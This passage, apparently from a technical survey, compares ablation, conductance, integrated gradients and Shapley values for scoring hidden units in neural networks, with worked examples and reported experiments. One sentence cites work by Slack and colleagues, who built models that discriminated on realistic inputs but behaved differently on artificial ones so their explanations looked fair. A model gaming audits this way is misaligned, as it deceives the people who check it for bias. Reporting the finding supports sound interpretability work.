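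Evidence from deeper networks is mixed. *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019) used the slope to estimate the squared change in loss from removing a neuron, and reported significant agreement with the actual change. Gutknecht and colleagues found much weaker agreement. They trained a handwritten-digit classifier with five hidden layers ten times from different starting weights, then zeroed each neuron, one at a time, in the three layers that had only five neurons. They also calculated a slope-based score that takes absolute values before averaging, so that positive and negative slopes can't cancel. Its rank correlation with the drop in accuracy was 0.21, 0.20 and 0.30 in the three layers. The information that only the removed neuron carried correlated more strongly with the drop, at 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83.

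### Redundancy and necessity

Even an exact ablation score can seem to give the wrong answer. Suppose that either of two hidden units is enough to make the network answer correctly. Removing one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there, and so both get an ablation score of zero for accuracy. Removing both would ruin the answer. (The logit itself would register each removal, since the weights are fixed and the surviving unit's term doesn't grow to compensate.)

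Gutknecht and colleagues' networks show how large this effect can be. In the ordinary networks, zeroing one neuron lowered test accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average, depending on the layer. The researchers then trained more networks while silencing one randomly chosen neuron in one of the five-neuron layers on every pass. Zeroing a neuron in that layer now lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, although the intact networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones. Everything the later layers receive about the image still passes through these five neurons, so it would be strange to conclude that they hardly matter.

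Language models contain similar cases. No single neuron is necessary in the group of six that Shilov and colleagues linked to choosing a word that starts with a vowel after "an". They again removed most of the other neurons in the same layers and measured the change in the predictions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. The divergence was 0.06 with all six neurons present, between 0.06 and 0.07 with any one removed, and 4.56 with all six removed. The neuron with the largest effect on its own was as replaceable as the rest. Not every group is redundant, however. In a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt, removing one neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

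Defenders of ablation can reply that zero is the correct score for a redundant unit. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes ablation as a test of whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. If either of two units is enough to produce the behaviour, neither is necessary, and an engineer can safely delete one. Deleting both because each scored zero separately would be a mistake. Skeletonization guards against this by removing one unit at a time and recalculating the scores, since the second unit's relevance rises once the first is gone.

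The reply is right about necessity, but necessity is not additive across units. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) gives an example from transformers trained to sort.

Removing certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1% each, while *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* reports a loss of 43.8% from removing them together.

One response is to remove whole groups of units, as Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) did in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* They studied digit classifiers with a single hidden layer of 200 units and chose the groups by Shapley value. When training included a penalty on large weights, they could zero 160 units at once without losing accuracy, while zeroing the other 40 reduced accuracy to chance. Without the penalty, zeroing the top 40 still left an accuracy of about 50%, because the computation was spread over more units.

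Another response is to remove a pattern of activity that many units share. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that ablating a unit that distinguishes function words from content words in a small language model had a negligible effect on predictions. Removing the corresponding direction from the layer's whole output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of the same size. This is strong evidence that the network uses the distinction, but it does not provide a score for the individual unit.

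Measuring whether each hidden unit is necessary is therefore not enough to divide an output among them. If two units each score zero but the answer depends on having at least one of them, their scores do not explain the answer. Giving them credit requires removing them together as well as one at a time, which the Shapley value does by averaging over sets of units.

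## The view that a unit's score is the change that flows through it

Conductance measures the change that passes through each unit as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value, whereas ablation compares only two states of the network. Dhamdhere and colleagues based conductance on integrated gradients, an earlier method for scoring input features.

### Integrated gradients

In a linear function such as F = 2x1 + 3x2, each input contributes its coefficient times its value. The gradient is the nearest thing to a coefficient in a neural network, but it varies from point to point, and at some points it is badly misleading.

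Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). This function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, which is known as saturation. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives x a score of zero, even though raising x from 0 to 2 changes the output by 1.

Integrated gradients get round the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

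IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i dα, with the gradient at the point x′ + α(x − x′).

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in x gives the correct score of 1.

The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Each small step along the line from x′ to x changes the output by the sum, over all inputs, of the gradient times the step in that input. Adding up these products along the line for one input gives that input's score, and adding up the scores of all inputs gives the total change in output.

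In the three-unit example network, the straight path from the baseline (0, 0) to the input (2, 1) runs through the points (2α, α). Unit 3 is off until the inputs sum to 1, at α = 1/3. The gradient of the logit with respect to x1 is 2 for the first third of the path and 0.5 for the rest, which averages to 1. Since x1 changes by 2, the score for x1 is 2. The gradient for x2 is 3 and then 1.5, which also gives a score of 2. The two scores sum to 4, which equals the rise in the logit from −1 to 3. Using only the gradient at (2, 1) would give scores of 1 and 1.5, leaving 1.5 of the rise unexplained.

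### From inputs to hidden units

An input can affect the output only through the hidden units. The chain rule of calculus expresses this as a sum:

∂F/∂x_i = Σ_j (∂F/∂h_j) × (∂h_j/∂x_i).

Putting this sum into the formula for integrated gradients splits each input's score into one part per hidden unit. The conductance of unit j collects its parts from all the inputs:

Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) × (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα.

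For the example network's logit, the parts are as follows.

| | Through unit 1 | Through unit 2 | Through unit 3 | Integrated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| x2 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Conductance | 4 | 3 | −3 | 4 |

The rows sum to the integrated gradients and the columns to the conductances. Both sets total 4, so conductance inherits completeness. Here the conductances equal the output terms because every unit is zero on the baseline input and affects the logit through a constant weight.

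Conductance is more useful when a non-linear function follows the hidden unit. Suppose a unit computes y = 2x and the output is min(y, 1). At x = 1 the output has saturated, so gradient times activation gives the unit a score of zero. Conductance gives the unit a score of 1 because it counts the change along the whole path from x = 0 to x = 1, and the output rises from 0 to 1 over the first half.

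Gradient times activation can also overshoot. If the unit computes y = x and the output is max(y − 1, 0), an input of 1.1 produces an output of only 0.1. The gradient there is 1, so gradient times activation is 1.1, but conductance is 0.1. (Dhamdhere and colleagues print max for min in the first example and use an input just below 1 in the second, but their conclusions need the versions given here.)

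### A shorter formula

The definition of conductance seems to require the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues reported that their implementation "didn't scale very well", so they tested only 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that most of this computation is unnecessary.

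Their proof takes three steps. First, x_i − x′_i is the rate at which input i changes along the path, dx_i/dα, because the input moves in a straight line at constant speed. Second, the sum over inputs can move inside the integral, since ∂F/∂h_j is the same in every term:

Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) × [Σ_i (∂h_j/∂x_i) × (dx_i/dα)] dα.

Third, by the chain rule, the expression in square brackets is just the rate at which the unit's own activation changes:

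Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂h_j) × (dh_j/dα) dα.

The inputs have dropped out. Conductance is the gradient with respect to the unit, added up over the changes in the unit's activation. To compute it, one runs the network at n evenly spaced points on the path and takes

Σ_k (∂F/∂h_j at point k) × (h_j at point k − h_j at point k − 1).

Completeness provides a check on whether n is large enough. The example network's probability of "yes" rises from 0.269 at (0, 0) to 0.953 at (2, 1), a change of 0.684. The conductances add up to 0.500 with three steps and 0.681 with 100 steps. For ordinary integrated gradients, Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5%.

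### Which path?

The shorter formula shows that conductance depends on the path the activations take, not only on where they start and finish. When the input moves in a straight line, the activations usually follow a bent path. In the example network, unit 3 stays at zero for the first third of the way and then rises faster than the others. One could instead move the activations in a straight line from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 2), so that all three units rise together.

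*Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation for the attribution software library Captum, lists both methods under the names "layer conductance" and "layer integrated gradients". Captum's "neuron integrated gradients" attributes a neuron's activation to the inputs, but Shrikumar and colleagues use the same name for their version of conductance.

Arora and colleagues sort out further variants in an appendix to their work on language model neurons. They call conductance "arguably the most principled" way to apply integrated gradients inside a network, but note that recent benchmarks don't use it. They describe two methods that researchers have used instead:

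- IG-inputs, from Hanna and colleagues in 2024, moves the input as conductance does. It then averages the unit's gradient over the whole path and multiplies by the unit's total change in activation. This matches conductance only if the unit changes at a steady rate or its gradient is constant.
- IG-activations, from Marks and colleagues in 2025, leaves the input alone and moves the activation from its baseline value to its actual value.

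For the logit of the example network, all these methods give 4, 3 and −3. For the probability, they disagree. (The totals add the unrounded scores.)

| Score for the probability | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.556 | 0.417 | −0.290 | 0.684 |
| Straight line between activations | 0.684 | 0.513 | −0.513 | 0.684 |
| IG-inputs | 0.556 | 0.417 | −0.417 | 0.556 |
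| IG-activations, one unit at a time | 0.684 | 0.453 | −0.045 | 1.091 |
| Gradient × activation at (2, 1) | 0.181 | 0.136 | −0.136 | 0.181 |

The timing of unit 3 explains the difference between the first two rows. As the input moves, unit 3 stays off while the probability climbs from 0.269 to 0.791, and the sigmoid is flattening out by the time the unit turns on. On the straight line between activations, unit 3 is already rising during the steep part. IG-inputs multiplies unit 3's change by an average gradient that includes the steep part, when the unit was still off, so the IG-inputs scores don't add up to 0.684.

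The IG-activations row follows Arora and colleagues' formula literally, moving one unit while the others stay at their actual values. Integrating the gradient along this path gives the difference in output between its two ends, so the score equals the unit's ablation score and loses completeness. If the whole layer moves at once, IG-activations follows the straight-line path in the second row.

### Agreement with ablation

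The experiments that compare these scores all use deeper networks, where the scores can differ even for a logit. For each of 100 images, Dhamdhere and colleagues selected the ten filters with the highest conductance in Inception, their image-recognition network. They silenced each filter separately and recorded the drop in the logit of the predicted label. They then correlated the drops with the filters' conductance, and repeated the process with other scores. They ran a similar comparison on 100 inputs to a smaller network that classifies text as positive or negative.

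| Score | Correlation with ablation, Inception | Correlation with ablation, sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × activation | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Internal influence | 0.487 | −0.43 |
| Activation | 0.07 | 0.19 |

*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) introduced internal influence, which averages a unit's gradient over a chosen set of inputs, here the points on the path, without multiplying by the change in activation. For the logit of a network with one hidden layer, internal influence is the unit's output weight. Dhamdhere and colleagues attribute the negative correlation in the sentiment network to the factors that internal influence omits, because one of those factors was mostly negative in that network.

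Gradient times activation looks like the best score on these figures, but Dhamdhere and colleagues think the test artificially favours it, because removing one filter while the rest of the network stays near its actual state is much like measuring a gradient with one large step. They expected the test to distinguish conductance and gradient times activation from the other two scores, but not from each other. That seems right, and it also means that anyone who only wants to predict the effect of removing a single unit has little reason to prefer conductance.

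Silencing several filters together gave clearer results. Silencing filters in order of conductance changed Inception's prediction after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of the 100 images needed more than ten. Silencing the top ten filters by internal influence instead changed the prediction for only 5 images.

Conductance beat gradient times activation at picking filters that identify a class of images. Dhamdhere and colleagues chose filters by each score and trained a simple linear classifier on them, using four sets of five labels. With five filters, the average accuracy was 69% for conductance, 57% for gradient times activation, 49% for internal influence and 47% for activation. With 20 filters, conductance led gradient times activation by only 88% to 84%. The test set had just 20 images per label. The results are also only indirect evidence about attribution, because a filter can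 be informative about a class without having much effect on the network's own answer.

#### The handwritten-digit test

Shrikumar and colleagues used a network that recognises handwritten digits, and defined its output as the largest logit minus the average logit. In each of its two convolutional layers, they found the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from their values on an all-black image. They reset all of these neurons to their black-image values at once, and compared the actual change in the output with the sum of the neurons' scores.

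| Score | Mean absolute error, first layer | Mean absolute error, second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance, 10 steps | 457.90 | 255.54 |
| Conductance, 100 steps | 458.55 | 255.71 |
| Gradient × change in activation | 457.30 | 255.33 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule only | 454.39 | 255.14 |
| DeepLIFT, default rules | 422.16 | 145.74 |

Lower is better, so conductance did very slightly worse than the plain gradient estimate in both layers, and extra steps didn't help. DeepLIFT, an older method, did best. It works backwards from the output, using fixed rules to divide each unit's difference from its baseline value among the units that feed it. It took about 15 seconds, against 564 for conductance with ten steps. Its drawback is that it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function.

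Shrikumar and colleagues warn against generalising from the near-tie between conductance and the gradient estimate, because the gradient estimate is vulnerable to saturation. They measured logits to avoid saturation in the softmax, but this choice also removed one of the conditions in which conductance should do better.

In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) found that ranking neurons by conductance is more useful in some layers than in others. They averaged each neuron's conductance over the training images of ResNet-152, a deep image classifier, then zeroed neurons in order of score. In an early convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed accuracy, while removing the lowest-scoring first generally did less harm than removing neurons at random. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference.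 They suggest that importance is spread evenly there, as it might be in a network with 1,000 possible answers.

#### Newer comparisons in language models

Averaging along a path takes several backward passes and doesn't always produce a better score. Arora and colleagues compared IG-activations, which they computed with ten backward passes, to RelP, which needs only one. RelP multiplies a neuron's change in activation by a gradient from a simplified copy of the model that freezes parts of the non-linear operations at their values on the current input. In almost every setting, RelP found smaller groups of neurons that reproduced the model's verb agreement.

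Arora and colleagues also report results from a benchmark that scores connections between large components of Llama 3.1, such as all the neurons in a layer. The average error was 0.08 for a plain gradient estimate, 0.10 for the version that integrates over inputs, and 0.16 for the version that integrates over activations. When the benchmark scored the components themselves, integration lowered the error from 0.45 to 0.41.

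Sometimes the choice of method hardly affects which neurons rank highest. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, looked for the neurons that handle subject-verb agreement in the language model pythia-1b. RelP and integrated gradients on activations shared 44 of their top 50 neurons, and all 18 neurons in the final circuit were in the top 35 of both rankings. This overlap is reassuring about RelP's simplifications, which Yao and colleagues wanted to check. It is weaker evidence that the scores are right, since both methods multiply an activation, or a change in one, by some kind of gradient, and the comparison didn't include conductance.

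Scores can also agree on ranking but disagree on size. *FlyHack* (2026) removed connections one at a time from a vision model whose wiring follows a map of real neural connections. The gradient-based scores ranked the important connections highly whether the replacement value was zero, an average or a value from another input. But the sizes of the scores were meaningful only for the kind of replacement they were designed to match.

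### A path the network never takes

A unit's conductance depends partly on how the network behaves on artificial inputs. With a black image as the baseline, the path consists of dimmed copies of the actual image, and most of them may be unlike anything in the training data. Leino and colleagues argue that a score should depend only on a network's behaviour on inputs that occur in practice, because its behaviour elsewhere is unpredictable.

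The straight line between activations is worse in this respect. Its midpoint in the example network is (1, 0.5, 1), which no input can produce. The first two units have activations of 1 and 0.5 only for the input (1, 0.5), which gives unit 3 an activation of 0.5. Conductance at least uses only hidden activations that some input produces.

A more serious problem is that other paths through the inputs give different scores. If x1 moves from 0 to 2 before x2 moves from 0 to 1, unit 1 scores 0.808 for the probability and unit 2 scores 0.270. If x2 moves first, the scores are 0.287 and 0.612, so the ranking reverses. With unit 3 included, both sets of scores add up to 0.684, so completeness gives no reason to prefer either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that such path dependence is not necessarily an error, because attribution has no single answer without further assumptions.

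Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line by stating those assumptions as axioms. Besides completeness, they require that:

- an input that the function ignores scores zero;
- the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sum of their scores;
- two networks that compute the same function receive the same scores.

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" claims that only path methods satisfy all four axioms. To choose among the paths, it adds symmetry, which requires two interchangeable inputs to score the same if they have the same baseline value and the same actual value. It proves that the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this.

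Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the first claim is false as stated. It relies on a theorem about sharing costs, where a larger demand never lowers the total cost and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall as an input rises, so negative scores have to be allowed. Allowing them also allows paths that double back on themselves, which the theorem doesn't cover. They repaired the claim by adding an axiom that no score may be negative if moving any input towards its actual value never lowers the output. The methods that satisfy all the axioms, including this one, are those that follow a path that doesn't double back, or average over several such paths.

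They also point out that a hidden unit's activation can reverse direction even when the input moves in a straight line. This can't happen in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU or sigmoid units. The weighted sum z_j changes at a constant rate along the line, and neither function ever decreases, so each activation only rises or only falls.

Symmetry is harder to carry over to hidden units. Units 1 and 3 of the example network both go from 0 to 2. If they had the same output weight, they would be interchangeable to the output layer, but their conductances for the probability would still differ because unit 3 turns on later. Using a straight line between activations would give them equal scores, but that line passes through states the network can't reach. The axioms therefore support conductance less directly than they support integrated gradients for inputs. In the first version of their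 paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues claimed only that the definition of conductance was mathematically natural, not that it was uniquely best.

Researchers disagree about whether unit scores should satisfy completeness. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise internal influence using a network that computes −x and has a single unit in its last hidden layer, which passes its value straight to the output. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 1, yet the unit's internal influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures how sensitive the output is to a unit, not how much of the output is due to it, so influences need not add up to the change in output. They are right that these are different questions, but dividing an output among hidden units means asking how much of it is due to each, and it is reasonable to expect those shares to add up to the whole.

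Other scores can also meet these requirements, even when both completeness and symmetry are included. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that averaging over several paths can satisfy all the axioms, and they give the Shapley value as an example.

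## The view that a unit's score is its average effect across all subsets

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 as part of cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. In a neural network, the hidden units are the players, and the value function v(S) is the quantity measured when the units in the set S are active and all others are at their baseline values. The weights stay fixed, as in ablation. A unit's neuron Shapley value is the change in v from switching that unit on, averaged over all possible orders of switching on the units one at a time.

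This example uses the network's accuracy on the five inputs from the earlier ablation. The correct answer is "no" for (0, 0) and "yes" for the other four. The baseline is zero, and an undecided answer counts as wrong.

| Active units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 1 | 80% |
| 2 | 80% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 1 and 2 | 100% |
| 1 and 3 | 40% |
| 2 and 3 | 60% |
| All | 100% |

Three units have six possible orders. The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, as each unit comes on.

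| Order | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 60 | 60 | −40 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 40 | 60 | −20 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 20 | 60 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Average | 40 | 50 | −10 |

The averages add up to 80, which is the rise from 20% with no units to 100% with all of them. The ablation scores are 40, 60 and 0. Ablation tests unit 3 only in the full network, where removing it changes no answers. The Shapley value also covers the cases where exactly one other unit is active, in which unit 3 lowers accuracy.

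### The formula

Different orders often involve the same comparison, so one can group them by the set S of units that are already on:

φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of hidden units, |S| is the number of units in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out unit j. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before unit j. With three units, the fraction is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one other unit, and 1/3 when S contains both. Unit 1 therefore scores 60/3 + 20/6 + 20/6 + 40/3 = 40, as before.

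Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Each size of S gets the same total weight, so this isn't a plain average over subsets. A plain average, which game theorists call the Banzhaf value, would give the three units scores of 35, 45 and −15, which add up to 65 rather than 80.

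### When either of two units is enough

Ablation scores two units at zero when either alone is enough to produce the answer. Suppose a network has two hidden units, each with an output term of 2, and an output bias of −1.5. Let v(S) be 1 if the answer is "yes" when only the units in S are on, and 0 otherwise. Either unit alone brings the logit to 0.5, which is enough for "yes". Turning on the first unit therefore changes the answer, and turning on the second has no further effect. Each unit comes first in half of the orders, so its average effect is 1/2.

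If the bias is lowered to −3, one unit alone leaves the logit at −1, and the answer becomes "yes" only when both units are on. Whichever unit is turned on last then accounts for the whole change in the answer, and each unit again scores 1/2. Ablation gives each unit a score of 0 in the network with the spare unit and 1 in the network that requires both. The Shapley values add up to the total change of 1 in both networks, but they can't distinguish two units that duplicate each other from two that are both required.

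A separate interaction score can distinguish duplicate units from units that have an effect only together. For two units, it is the effect of having both minus the effects of each alone. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for the duplicates and 1 − 0 − 0 = +1 for the other pair.

### The axioms

The argument for this particular average is that no other rule meets four requirements:

- Completeness, or efficiency: the scores add up to the value with all units active minus the value with none.
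- Symmetry: two units that make the same difference to every set of other units get the same score.
- Null player: a unit that never changes the value scores zero.
- Additivity: a unit's score for the sum of two value functions is the sum of its scores for each.

Shapley's original list had only three axioms because, as the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* shows, his version of efficiency also covers null players.

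Additivity here refers to value functions, not to the logit being a sum over hidden units. It is useful in practice because it makes a unit's score for accuracy on a dataset the average of its scores on the individual inputs. In Ghorbani and Zou's example, hospitals that can't share patient data each calculate the scores on their own patients, and someone else then combines them.

The proof that these axioms leave only one rule uses a building block for each set of units R, a value function that equals 1 when every unit in R is active and 0 otherwise. Units outside R are null players, so they score zero. Units inside R are interchangeable and must share a total of 1, so each scores 1/|R|. Apart from a constant, any value function is a unique weighted sum of these blocks, so additivity fixes every score. The network with the spare unit is the block for unit 1, plus the block for unit 2, minus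 the block for both, so unit 1's score is 1 + 0 − 1/2 = 1/2.

In Ghorbani and Zou's formula, the scores add up to the full network's performance minus its performance with every unit off, although they say the sum is the full network's performance. The difference hardly matters for a classifier with 1,000 classes, which would be right about 0.1% of the time by chance. For a classifier with two classes, it could be half of the full network's performance.

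### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation needs v(S) for every subset, and n units have 2^n subsets. Three units need 8 evaluations, but 200 units would need about 1.6 × 10^60.

The usual solution is to draw orders at random and average each unit's changes. Each order takes about n evaluations and provides one sample for every unit. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders. In the accuracy example, unit 1's changes have a standard deviation of 16.3 points, so 100 random orders would give its score to within about 1.6 points, and 400 orders to within about 0.8. If all the units share the same orders, the estimates add up to the right total even with few orders, because the changes along each order add up to that total.

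Researchers began using sampling to estimate the value soon after it was introduced. An early memorandum used random sampling to estimate the values for the US electoral college, a game with 51 players, and Mann and Shapley (1962) then calculated them exactly in *Values of Large Games, VI*. Both calculations showed a systematic bias in favour of the larger states. A game with 51 players has more than 2 × 10^15 coalitions, but exact calculation is easier for a weighted vote because whether a coalition wins depends only on its total number of votes.

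A yes-or-no answer from a network with one hidden layer has the same form. For a given input and a baseline of zero, the output terms act as the votes, though they can be negative. The answer is "yes" when the active terms add up to more than −b. After rounding the terms to a few decimal places, one can add units one at a time and count how many subsets of each size reach each total. The amount of computation then depends on the number of units and the number of possible totals, instead of doubling with each extra unit. Averaging the results over inputs gives the scores for accuracy. The 2^n evaluations are therefore a much smaller obstacle in a shallow network than in a deep one.

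### From lesion studies to image networks

Neuroscientists were the first to apply the Shapley value to the parts of a network. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) described multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which calculates each element's contribution from the results of experiments that disable several elements at once. They applied it to a model of the circuit that controls swimming in the lamprey, and to experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling.

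Experiments on animals can't cover every subset. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalysed a study in which a laser had destroyed sensory neurons in a worm that finds food by following chemicals. The study had tested 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight pairs of neurons. Kaufman and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the rest, and it explained 65% to 80% of the variance in tests on held-out combinations. One pair received a negative score, and later work had found that this pair helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. The same group's *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) extended the method to artificial networks of up to 100 elements, which controlled simulated agents looking for food.

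Ghorbani and Zou's network was far larger. Inception-v3, a deep image classifier, has 17,216 filters below its output layer, and they took all of them as the players, with accuracy as the value. They used the mean baseline described earlier and combined three ways of saving time:

- They sampled random orders, testing each set of filters on a random batch of 128 images.
- They stopped following an order once so few filters remained that performance had collapsed, and counted all further changes as zero. This truncation made the calculation about ten times faster.
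- They treated the search for the 100 highest-scoring filters as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which one has to find the best of several options from noisy trials. Each filter had an upper and a lower confidence bound, and they sampled it further only while the cut-off for the top 100 lay between the two.

On a smaller network, the bandit method needed 8.7% as many samples as plain sampling, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.988.

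Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference. When Ghorbani and Zou chose filters by conductance instead, they had to remove about twice as many to reduce accuracy to chance. On 100 machines, the Shapley values took 21 hours to compute and conductance took 19.

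The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley value because its value function was accuracy, which the test also measured, whereas conductance divides up a network's output on individual images. But the advantage holds across several tasks. In the face-recognition repair, removing the filters with the most negative Shapley values raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%. Average accuracy across four groups of faces rose from 84.9% to 91.7%, compared with 88.7% when the filters were chosen by conductance. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for filters that matter for recognising one class of image, such as zebras. The filters with the highest Shapley values again did more damage when removed together than those with the highest ablation scores.

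Removing a random 10% of Inception-v3's filters is enough to break the network, so nearly all of a filter's score comes from subsets that keep more than 90% of the filters. Although the score is defined as an average over all subsets, in this network it mostly measures a filter's effect when few other filters have been removed.

Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026) have since used the same sampling methods in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* to decide which filters to freeze when a network learns a new task. Their method beat the next-best method that stores no old data by 2.88 percentage points on one version of the problem and 6.46 on another. This shows that the scores are useful, but it isn't a direct test of them, because the competing methods differ in more than how they score filters.

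### Scoring one layer at a time

Ghorbani and Zou's objection to scoring one layer by itself matters in a deep network because doing so can change the scores. Suppose unit A in the first hidden layer affects the output only through unit B in the second, and the answer is right only when both are active. If only the first layer's units are players, B is always on and A scores 1. If the units of both layers are players, A and B share the credit equally, so each scores 1/2.

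A network with one hidden layer has no unit B, so the objection does not apply. Units within the layer can still interact, as the example of unit 3 shows, and the Shapley value includes those interactions.

The complaint would still apply to *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value* (2025), which treats the neurons of a single layer as the players. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks learn a separate function for each connection and can have several layers.

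### Digit classifiers with one hidden layer

Dixit and colleagues trained digit classifiers with one hidden layer of 200 units on MNIST, a standard collection of images. These classifiers are the closest to the networks discussed here. The researchers used accuracy as the value function and zero as the baseline. In ten trials, they compared networks trained with an L1 penalty (proportional to the absolute size of the weights), with an L2 penalty (proportional to their squares), and with no penalty.

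In the removals described earlier, the networks trained with a penalty needed only their 40 highest-scoring units and could do without the other 160. Low Shapley values alone don't guarantee that a group of units is expendable. If any one of 100 units is enough to produce the right answer, each scores only 1/100, but the network fails if all 100 are removed. Dixit and colleagues therefore had to remove the 160 units together to establish that these networks didn't need them.

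In networks trained without a penalty on the weights, a unit's Shapley value had close to zero correlation with the size of its weights for layers of up to about 50 units. Weight size is a common basis for pruning, but it would have been almost useless for ranking these units. One possible reason is that ReLU units can be rescaled freely, and the training objective favours no particular scale unless it includes a penalty on the weights. Such a penalty makes the size of the weights more meaningful.

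### A unit that single removals missed

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single removals with Shapley values in a network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. The network had only 19 neurons and 51 connections, but it was not single-layered. An evolutionary algorithm had designed its wiring, which included loops. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play.

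Two input neurons ranked as the most important in tests that removed one neuron at a time. Removing neuron 0, the output for "no action", had little effect. But neuron 0 ranked first when Fakhar and Hilgetag estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons.

Neuron 0's importance was traced to its connection to itself. One of the inputs tends to activate the neuron, and this loop suppresses it. Cutting only the loop makes the network output "no action" too often, so the player stands still and gets shot. Cutting both the loop and the connection from that input restores the score. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect, because a second injury repairs the damage from the first.

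In the three-unit network, removing unit 2 lowers accuracy on the five inputs from 100% to 40%, but removing unit 3 as well raises it to 80%. Without unit 2, unit 3's negative term outweighs unit 1's contribution.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single removals give biased results, which is fair if the aim is to divide the network's performance among its neurons. But there is no independent measure of how much each neuron matters, and removing neuron 0 from the intact network really is harmless. Single removals also found the loop when Fakhar and Hilgetag applied them to connections instead of neurons. The experiment is good evidence that the two scores can rank the same units very differently, but weaker evidence that one ranking is wrong.

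### Cost

*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) calls the computational burden a common criticism of Shapley values. This criticism is serious for deep networks. Even with sampling, Dixit and colleagues' analysis of Mixtral, a large language model, took nine days. In a network with one hidden layer, each subset needs only a new output sum, so computing time is seldom a good reason to choose another score.

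### Combinations that no input produces

Most of the subsets in the average correspond to networks that nobody would run. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that replacing some input features and keeping others makes the scores depend on artificial inputs. Leino and colleagues have the same concern about paths. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and colleagues, who built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the resulting explanations looked fair.

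Hidden units raise the same problem. At the input (2, 1), the example network's activations are (2, 1, 2), and leaving each unit on or switching it off gives eight combinations. Four of these never occur, whatever the input. For instance, unit 3 can't have an activation of 2 while units 1 and 2 are both at zero, because two inputs that are zero or less can't add up to 3.

The objection also applies to ablation, because removing any one of the three units at (2, 1) also produces an impossible combination. It is weaker for a network with one hidden layer. In a deep network, an unusual combination passes through further trained layers, which may respond erratically. Here the units feed only into the output sum, and each unit's term in that sum is the same whatever the other units are doing. It is still doubtful whether the network's outputs for impossible combinations are relevant to the outputs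 it actually produces.

### Fair shares and good explanations

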